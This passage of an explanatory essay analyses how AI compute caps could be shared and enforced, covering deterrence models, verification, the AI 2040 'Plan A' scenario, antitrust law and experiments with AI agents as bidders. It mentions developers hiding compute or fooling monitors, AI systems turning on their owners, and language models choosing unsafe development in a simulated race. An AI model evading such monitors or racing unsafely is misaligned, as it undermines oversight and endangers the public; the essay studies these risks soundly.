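10 ≥ 14(1 − δ) + 6δ, or δ ≥ (14 − 10)/(14 − 6) = 0.5.

For any payoffs of this kind, the discount factor must be at least

(cheating − keeping)/(cheating − breakdown).

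B may not notice the breach. If it detects each breach with probability q, A still gains 4 at once, but the later loss of 4 a year becomes less likely. The condition is then

δ ≥ 4/(4 + 4q).

The required discount factor rises to 0.67 if B detects half of all breaches and to 0.91 if it detects one in ten. Slow detection also helps a cheater. If the payoffs are monthly and the monthly discount factor is 0.9, a cheater loses from a breach that B discovers after six months but gains from one that stays hidden for seven.

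The discount factor must also reflect the chance that the contest continues. A developer that values next year at 90% of this year, but sees only an even chance that the contest will still be going, has an effective discount factor of 0.45 and will cheat. A known end date is worse, because nobody can punish a breach in the final year. Both developers will cheat then, which leaves them no reason to cooperate the year before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier year.

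### A decisive lead

Retaliation is possible only if the rival can still compete. Suppose a breach has a chance w of giving A a lead that B can never close, after which A gets 30 a year. Otherwise the race follows as before. After the first year, A expects 30w + 6(1 − w), or 6 + 24w, a year. If w is one in ten, A will keep its quota only if its discount factor is at least 0.71. If w is one in six or more, cheating gives A 14 in the first year and an expected 10 or more in each later year, so A does better by cheating however patient it is. Above one in six, patience makes the temptation stronger, because most of the gain comes later. B can do the same calculation and may decide to cheat first.

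The lead is worth less if the winning system might turn on its owner. Suppose there is an even chance that it turns on A and leaves A with nothing. The lead is then worth 15 a year on average, and patience stops mattering only once A's chance of winning it reaches 44%. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that this is where AI differs most from nuclear weapons. Countries control their warheads well, but Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people.

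In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's work, a reader objected that two countries that fear AI will simply agree on a lower cap, and that each will still gain by slightly exceeding it. This is right about small breaches, but later retaliation can deter those. Fear matters more for the large breaches that retaliation cannot deter.

### Small treaties and shallow ones

With more than two parties, each can also hope that the others will cooperate even if it doesn't. The economist Scott Barrett showed in 1994 that self-enforcing environmental treaties therefore tend to have few members or achieve little.

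A simple version of the model has five developers. Each unit of compute that any of them gives up reduces a shared risk and is worth 1 to every developer, while giving up q units costs a developer q²/2. A developer acting alone gives up 1 unit. Treaty members choose what is best for them jointly, so k members give up k units each:

| Members | Each member gives up | Member's payoff | Payoff to a member that leaves |
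|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 4.5 |

When one of five members leaves, the other four reduce their own sacrifices from 5 units to 4. This punishes the leaver only mildly, but a harsher punishment would also hurt the four. Members keep leaving until three remain. These three and the two outsiders give up 11 units in total, compared with 25 under a full treaty and 5 with no treaty. In this version, the limit would still be three with a hundred developers. Barrett found that large treaties can hold under other assumptions about costs and benefits, but mainly when cooperation adds little.

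A treaty that requires only small cuts can still be worthwhile, because it leaves developers with less to gain by defecting. If all five developers agree to give up 5 units each, any one of them could gain 8 by giving up only 1 while the others kept to the agreement. If they agree to give up 2 units each, the gain from defecting falls to 0.5, a sixteenth as much. The smaller cut still raises each developer's payoff from 4.5 to 8, which is 44% of the increase from the full cut.

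Barrett's result is less discouraging for AI than for the climate because there are fewer parties. In the model, a treaty between two countries would hold. Among the five leading developers, the three largest had 73% of the compute at the end of 2025. However, countries outside the treaty don't respond to it in the model, while a rival AI developer might buy the chips that members gave up and take their customers.

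Members can also penalize those who stay outside. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, restricts trade in those chemicals with countries that have not joined. William Nordhaus later proposed "climate clubs" whose members would put tariffs on goods from non-members. In the table, a penalty worth more than 4 would keep the fifth developer in the treaty. Since very few firms make advanced chips, refusing to sell them to outsiders could be such a penalty.

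Another reply is that patient parties can sustain deep cooperation by threatening to end it permanently after a breach. But A may doubt that B would race forever, since forgiving each other would raise both their payoffs from 6 to 10. The threat is more credible if B would want to carry it out. Suppose that after A breaches the agreement, A must keep to its quota for a year while B exceeds its own, and the year restarts if A refuses. B gets 14 during that year, so it has no reason to forgive A early. A gets 2, and accepts this if its discount factor is at least 0.5, the same threshold as before. The punishment can stay within the cap if A lends B part of its quota for the year.

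### What the parties have to check

The ways of dividing a cap differ in how much the parties need to enforce:

| Approach | What the parties enforce | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas, however chosen | Shares | Finding hidden compute |
| Permits, auctions and prize-sharing | Shares and payments | Collecting from a winner that no longer needs the others |
| Risk budgets and risk-weighted permits | Measured risk | Agreeing on the estimates |

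Without an enforcer, fixed quotas have the fewest requirements. Payments are workable if buyers pay before they receive a permit. Risk budgets require everything a compute quota does, plus risk estimates.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that inspectors can measure compute by operations per second, memory and the connections between devices. They can already verify, or will soon be able to verify, where it is and how a developer divides it between training and inference. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), countries could probably verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One possible scheme would put special-purpose monitoring hardware in each data centre and send its data to a facility that both sides had checked, where computers could test compliance without exposing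 private information.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that inspectors will need to know more than how much compute trained a model or what fraction of a company's compute went to training. To verify a ban on a dangerous kind of research, for example, they would need to know something about what the chips are doing.

Ordinary computers are a smaller problem for now. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run across scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, even with specialised chips. It cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which is too many for anyone to use in secret.

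### A window that may close

Verification may become much harder if governments wait. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers a regime that bans training runs above a compute threshold, moves large clusters into monitored data centres and tracks every new chip. Four kinds of development could defeat it:

- Chips spread too widely for governments to find them, or developers learn to fool the monitors.
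- Better methods make it possible to train dangerous models with little compute or on scattered machines.
- Somebody trains a dangerous model before the limit takes effect.
- Companies, the public or governments become unwilling to accept restraint.

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today, it would take about 3,700 in three years at the slow rate. At the fast rate it would take a single chip, and no quota on data centres would then be enough.

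A finished model is even harder to control. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run the trained model. The weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, need only about a terabyte of storage for the best open models, and there is no known way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. This matters for any plan that relies on retaliation after a breach, because destroying the cheater's data centres would not destroy copies stored elsewhere.

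Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return lies. Governments could limit sales to small buyers, keep chip manufacturing concentrated and require future chips to prove their location before they run. These steps cost relatively little and would not commit anyone to a cap. The strongest part of the argument is that a government can relax a tracking rule that proves unnecessary but cannot recall a published model. The timing is much less certain, as the range from 3 to 60 suggests.

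Barnett points to the START treaties, which let Washington and Moscow inspect each other's nuclear sites, as evidence that enemies can accept intrusive checks. However, an AI agreement would require both powers to open sensitive military sites that may contain AI chips, and neither seems willing to do so today.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed plan for a limit without a world authority is *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project. It describes how American and Chinese action could delay superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly everything, from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Rodriguez and Cox report that the AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, and that Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does.

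The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, and an unofficial *Executive summary* by another reader set out the main steps:

1. The United States and China declare their compute and pause all new training runs while they negotiate.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and use sales records to trace existing ones. The authors expect to find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's.
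4. Companies resume training below a common ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause again, at about the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work on making more powerful ones safe.

Each country regulates its own companies and the others verify that it does, without a global regulator. Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the initial monitoring hardware at several billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

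Under the plan's "total research transparency", frontier companies publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, but do not release the weights. The hope is that companies will race less if rivals can copy every improvement. One participant in the discussion of the scenario doubted this, since researchers also like to publish and publication attracts talent. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation, not from transparency alone.

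The scenario also has a cap with tradable permits. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, quotes a limit of fourfold annual growth in the total production of robots and compute. (Rodriguez and Cox mention one doubling a year, which may refer to the whole economy.) In 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. At that price, the robot permits would be worth $16 trillion, or roughly $47,000 per American. The proceeds fund a citizens' dividend, so the public receives much of the cap's value.

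A cap that allows fourfold growth is not strict, given that the world's compute recently grew 2.6 times in a year. It would restrict production only if AI-run factories expand much faster, as the proposal predicts. The cap also leaves open how to divide the total, and the review finds no obvious split that both the United States and China would accept. A per-person limit on robots would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to quotas based on present numbers. Their positions on compute would probably be reversed. Negotiating both caps together might help, because each country could concede on the resource it cares less about.

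Plan A relies on deterrence to address the risk of a decisive lead. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other could easily seize them. If the agreement collapsed, each side would destroy its own machines rather than lose them. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a related form of deterrence, in which states sabotage any rival's bid to dominate through AI, but Plan A would build the means of destruction into the agreement.

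The plan does not need perfect detection. *Additional research for Plan A* gives an 80% interval of 0.1–1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that China could hide at the start without giving the United States clear evidence. Alexander reports the authors' calculation that a project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the repeated game, the aim is to keep w small even if q is below one. Whether this works depends on how much progress a hidden project can make with little compute, and the authors say they are still very uncertain about that.

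### Is it a deal?

The main criticism of Plan A is that it specifies how countries watch and punish each other but not how they decide what to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives an example from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe and American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until China agrees to a joint ban. In general, countries ban whatever a majority, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe.

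The critic argues that agreements are supposed to limit such contests of strength, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure was meant to do. Governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle disagreements. The critic also doubts that a procedure would be easy to add, because any rule acceptable to one power would tend to be unacceptable to the other.

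One author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better system if somebody proposed one. The author argued that even without a better system, transparency and deterrence would improve on the present situation. The critic answered that the lack of structure would keep countries from joining.

The critic is right on the narrow point that weighting votes by clout predicts how bargaining will end but doesn't provide a rule for dividing anything. The reply is still a reasonable defence of the plan as a first step, since countries already bargain by clout and the plan would give them better information. It is less convincing for the quotas, because a country needs to know its share before it moves its data centres within a rival's reach.

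The critic also doubts that deterrence would work as it does with nuclear weapons. Radar can detect a missile launch, but the only evidence that an AI project is dangerous might be the opinions of experts who disagree. A country that depended less on chips than its rivals might also gain by destroying everyone's chips.

False alarms can greatly reduce the value of an agreement. In the example with payoffs of 10 and 6, let the discount factor be 0.9. A lasting agreement is then worth 100 to each developer, and racing from the start is worth 60. If there is a 10% chance each year that a false alarm ends the agreement, its value falls to 81. If the two sides also destroy each other's compute when the agreement ends, each is left with 2 a year instead of 6. This strengthens deterrence, lowering the required discount factor from 0.5 to 0.33, but it also reduces the agreement's value to 62, barely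 more than the value of racing. A plan like this needs a slow and reliable way to confirm a breach, but the fear of a decisive lead is a reason to confirm it quickly.

Tom Davidson raises a related problem in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. While the agreement lasts, countries accumulate compute they are barred from using to speed up AI research. If the agreement fails, they could use all of that compute for the research at once. Davidson adds that a defector could gain a large lead almost immediately by adopting software techniques the agreement had banned. Plan A depends on destroying the new compute in time.

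One alternative is to slow the growth of compute instead of algorithmic progress. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that this would be easier to enforce and would leave less compute unused. The drawback is that better algorithms would also help hidden projects. Still, this approach suits a self-enforcing agreement better because chips are easier to check than algorithms.

Other objections concern whether people would accept the plan. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a reader who cannot imagine Canadian voters allowing thousands of Chinese data centres. *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that governments could read almost everything people ask AI systems, because the plan guarantees privacy for only a tiny fraction of compute. The author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that most alternatives carry a greater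 risk of surveillance.

The agreement does not have to last forever. Alexander notes that the START treaties lasted a few decades and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, so Plan A aims to finish the safety work within a decade or two. A fixed end in 2040 would risk the unravelling described earlier. Plan A partly avoids this by letting the pause continue until the safety problems are solved.

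### When a safety agreement is a cartel

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The companies could in principle act sooner by agreeing on quotas among themselves, but competition law is an obstacle.

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally treat a plain agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its motive, and executives can go to prison for it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. A court might be more lenient with a compute quota, which limits an input rather than the final product, if it were part of a genuine joint safety standard, but no company could count on that.

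European Union law is more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit production, technical development or investment, and a compute cap could do all three. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, even though the companies had not fixed prices.

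Article 101 exempts agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and enough competition remains. Developers could argue that avoiding a catastrophe benefits consumers. But they would have to judge for themselves whether they qualified, and could face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they were wrong.

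Competition law also weakens the conditions that make an agreement self-enforcing. Its rules are meant to break up cartels, and they would work just as well against one formed for safety. An illegal agreement is void, so no court will uphold it. Developers would need to monitor one another's compute, but exchanging that information can itself be evidence of collusion. Leniency programmes, which spare the first company to confess, give each member another reason to defect.

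Developers still have some options under antitrust law. A developer may slow down on its own, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, although publicly offering to slow down if rivals do the same could look like an invitation to collude. American companies may jointly ask the government to impose a cap, because the courts protect such petitions. The Defense Production Act also allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials would first have to find that a less restrictive agreement could not achieve the same purpose, and the defence would not apply under European or Chinese law.

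A cap that governments impose by law is safest for the companies, because each would be obeying a rule rather than making a pact with its rivals. Each government could also punish breaches in its own country, so only the agreement between governments would have to hold without an enforcer.

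## AI agents as the parties

Enforcement is much easier when the parties are AI agents on one company's platform. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that acts for a person or a firm. The platform's operator can measure how much compute each agent uses and stop any agent that exceeds its quota, so the division does not have to be self-enforcing. But the operator cannot control what agents do on other platforms. An agent that has used up its quota can buy compute elsewhere, and separate limits on each platform do not cap total use.

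In other respects, agents are harder to treat fairly than developers. Anyone can copy an agent at almost no cost, and its preferences depend on its instructions.

### Copies

Suppose users A, B and C have one agent each, and a platform divides 90 chip-hours equally among the agents. Each user gets 30. If A starts six more copies, A's seven agents get 70 chip-hours, and B and C get 10 each. B and C then have the same reason to make copies.

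*Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Fernandez, 2026) proves that if a rule gives every agent an equal share regardless of who owns it, an owner of m out of N agents gets m/N of the total. An owner who makes enough copies of its agents can therefore get nearly everything. A fixed allowance for each agent is even worse for a cap, because every copy raises the total amount allowed.

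The remedy is to give each owner one quota that all of their agents share. Owners then gain nothing by copying agents, but the operator has to know who owns each one. This is simple when every agent belongs to a paying account and much harder in open markets. *AgentValve* (2026) reports more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026 in blockchain-based markets, where agents can join without a central operator's permission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends at most one root credential per person, with every agent tied to the person behind it, but adds that the necessary identity checks are not easy to scale.

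Credentials that identify individual people don't establish what counts as one firm, since a company with 1,000 employees might collect 1,000 of them. Some rules for dividing claims also let developers gain by splitting into several companies, but a new subsidiary takes time to set up and leaves legal records. With only a handful of leading developers, auditors could probably trace who owns what, so duplication is mainly a problem for software agents.

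### Equal budgets for users

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest dividing a platform's resources with an auction based on the work of Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwrecked people bidding for an island's resources with equal numbers of clamshells. In the version for agents:

1. Every user gets the same amount of a virtual currency.
2. Each user's agent bids for compute, data, priority slots and specialised tools, following the user's instructions.
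3. The bids determine the prices.
4. The result should pass Dworkin's envy test, meaning that no user would prefer another's purchases and unspent currency to their own.

This is an equal-budget market with agents as the buyers. The aim is for the outcome to depend on what users want, not on how capable their agents are.

Equal budgets make sense when the users are people with equal claims, such as members of a public computing pool. They make less sense for customers who have paid different amounts or for firms of very different sizes.

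The operator must also make sure that nobody collects two budgets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest proof of personhood, which could come from a network of people who vouch for one another or from an iris scan. The currency also must not be freely for sale, or wealth would again determine the shares. People who have no agent, or do not want one, would need another way to get their share.

The condition that agents be equally capable is the hardest to meet. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may bid more cleverly or do more with the same resources. Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested whether stronger models gain an advantage. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, Claude agents spent a week in December 2025 buying and selling belongings for 69 employees, who each had a $100 budget. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in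 Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the deals totaled just over $4,000. Sellers with the stronger model, Opus, earned $2.68 more per item on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average deal price of about $22, but the people with weaker agents did not notice the disadvantage.

These agents haggled over each item. Skill at haggling should matter less in a market where everyone faces the same prices, and an operator could also give every user the same bidding agent. Rival developers could not easily agree to use the same agent. If they negotiated through their own models, the developer with the most capable model would probably also have the best negotiator.

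### Bidding under uncertainty

Bidding is particularly difficult when an item is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much. A block of time on an untested chip might be such an item. The most optimistic bidder tends to win and pay too much, a problem known as the winner's curse.

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, simulated such auctions with copies of GPT-4o. The item's value was between $20 and $29, and each bidder saw an estimate that could be up to $20 too high or too low. On average, the highest of four such estimates is $12 too high, and the highest of seven is $15 too high. The table shows the winner's average profit in dollars under two payment rules:

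| Bidders | Winner pays own bid | Winners who made a profit under that rule | Winner pays second-highest bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 |

A bidder could have ruled out any loss by never bidding more than $20. People also overbid. In a laboratory experiment by John Kagel and Dan Levin, winners lost about $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. This mistake, known as the winner's curse, is therefore a concern for firms too. The sizes of the losses in the table apply only to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The newer GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly when bidders knew what the item was worth to them. When they did not, its errors were still about half as large as GPT-4o's.

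Wording also affects bids. When the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders who know their own values do best by bidding exactly those values. Shah and colleagues kept these rules but told bidders to think of their bid as the price at which they would drop out as the price rose. GPT-4o's average error fell from 11.8% to 6.2%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. Fair division theory takes each party's preferences as given, but an agent's bid may partly reflect how someone phrased its instructions. An absence of envy between agents therefore does not guarantee that their users are content.

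### Overconfident agents

Platforms can also auction tasks, giving each one to the agent that seems most likely to do it well. In Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, a planner breaks a question into steps, and models compete for each step by stating how confident they are. With p for a model's confidence, its score is

p^γ − β × cost,

where γ is between 0 and 1 and β sets how much cost matters. The highest score wins. In the main tests β was 0.001, so confidence decided nearly everything.

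Suppose one model claims to be 90% sure but is right 60% of the time, while another claims 80% and is right 75% of the time. If their costs are equal, the first wins the task. Zhou and colleagues therefore calibrated the models' confidence, using questions with known answers to adjust what each model claimed to how often it was right. For one Grok model, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 percentage points to 2. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five tests:

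| Test | Best single model | Auction without calibration | Auction with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| Scientific programming | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| Questions about scientific papers | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| Mathematics with images | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

On four of the five tests, the auction without calibration did worse than using the best model alone. Calibration more than made up the loss, but some of the gains are less certain than they look. The competition had only 30 problems, so the gain there is about one problem. On general knowledge, the calibrated system learned during the test which of its answers were right, and without that information it scored 70.7.

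This remedy works for software agents because somebody can check their answers to many questions. Optimism can also distort an auction of risk permits among developers, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to calibrate their estimates against. Developers would have a financial reason to exaggerate their safety, whereas the models in Zhou and colleagues' tests gained nothing by winning a task.

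### Agents in a race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play a simplified race between two AI companies:

1. In each round, both players choose between safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves them 1.5.
2. A safe player earns 1 point, or 0.6 if the other is unsafe. An unsafe player earns 2.4 points, or 2 if the other is also unsafe.
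3. From the fifth round on, there is a 20% chance after each round that the race ends.
4. The player in front wins 100 points but may then lose everything. The chance of that is the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) times the fraction of rounds in which the player chose unsafe development. If the players tie, they split the prize and each faces its own risk.

The average race lasts nine rounds. Two players who stay safe throughout get 59 points each. If one of them is unsafe once, it finishes ahead and wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, its chance of losing everything is 10%, and its expected score is 99. But if both are unsafe in every round, each has an expected score of 7.

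The table shows how often each kind of player chose unsafe development in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an earlier experiment, found that human participants often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90%, and that they did so more when they were behind.

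People also varied much more than copies of the same model. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play. People showed all 11, while nearly every race by the two Claude models fit one of two patterns. If many firms left such decisions to the same model, they would probably make the same mistakes at the same time.

A model's caution also depended heavily on its instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when it was in the lead. That figure fell to 6% when the prompt described the company's executive as very cautious, and rose to 63% when it described an executive who liked risk. A platform that wanted careful agents could therefore test them under the instructions users give as well as its own.

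It is unclear how well the models understood the game. In a detailed check, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The scores in the table therefore show what these models did in one game, not how safe they are in general.

The human results are more relevant to firms, since people still run AI companies. But the participants were not executives, and the danger in the game threatened only the winner. The experiment therefore does not show how rivals would treat a catastrophe that harmed them all.

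### Representatives and members

A firm might send one agent to obtain compute for its whole staff. *Delegated Fair Division* (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when representatives divide indivisible goods and then share them among their members.

If each representative cares only about which goods it gets, not how it later distributes them, the problem can be solved in two steps. The representatives divide the goods by any fair procedure, and each then uses a fair procedure to divide its share among its own members. This guarantees fairness between representatives and between colleagues, but not between members of different firms. Suppose two firms divide 12 identical time slots, six each. One firm has two members, who get three slots each, and the other has six members, who get one each. No one envies a colleague and neither firm envies the other, but a member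 with one slot would envy a member with three even if one of those three were removed.

Fairness among all members is harder to achieve. When the firms have equal numbers of members, and each firm's members rank the goods in the same order, a version of round-robin works. The firms take turns, and each sends a different member to pick until all its members have had a turn. Any envy, between firms or between members of any firm, is then over a single item.

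Stricter fairness between firms can make an allocation less fair among their members. Suppose two firms with two members each divide four slots, and everyone values the same slot at 10 and each of the others at 1. If the allocation must be envy-free up to any item between the firms, the firm with the valuable slot can have nothing else. If it had a second slot, its rival's slots would be worth at most 2, and the rival would still envy it after a slot worth 1 was removed. One of that firm's members therefore gets nothing, while someone in the other firm gets at least two slots. The member with nothing would still envy that person after any one slot was removed, so the allocation among members is not even envy-free up to one item.

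A firm can also envy another firm because it divides slots fairly among its own members. Suppose two firms with two members each divide 12 slots. Three of the four members value each slot at 1, but one member of the second firm values each at only 0.1. To pass the one-item test at both levels, each firm must get six slots and each member three. The second firm's slots are then worth 3.3 to its members. If it had the first firm's six slots, it could give them all to the member who values each at 1, for a total of 6, or 5 with one slot removed. It therefore still envies the first firm. Deligkas and colleagues show that this conflict disappears if the firm also judges its own slots by the best use it could make of them.

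These results apply to firms and governments as well as to software agents, because a government could receive a national quota and divide it among its companies. They assume that representatives want the greatest total benefit for their members. A platform could check how an agent distributes compute among its users, but a government would probably resist a similar check on its national quota.
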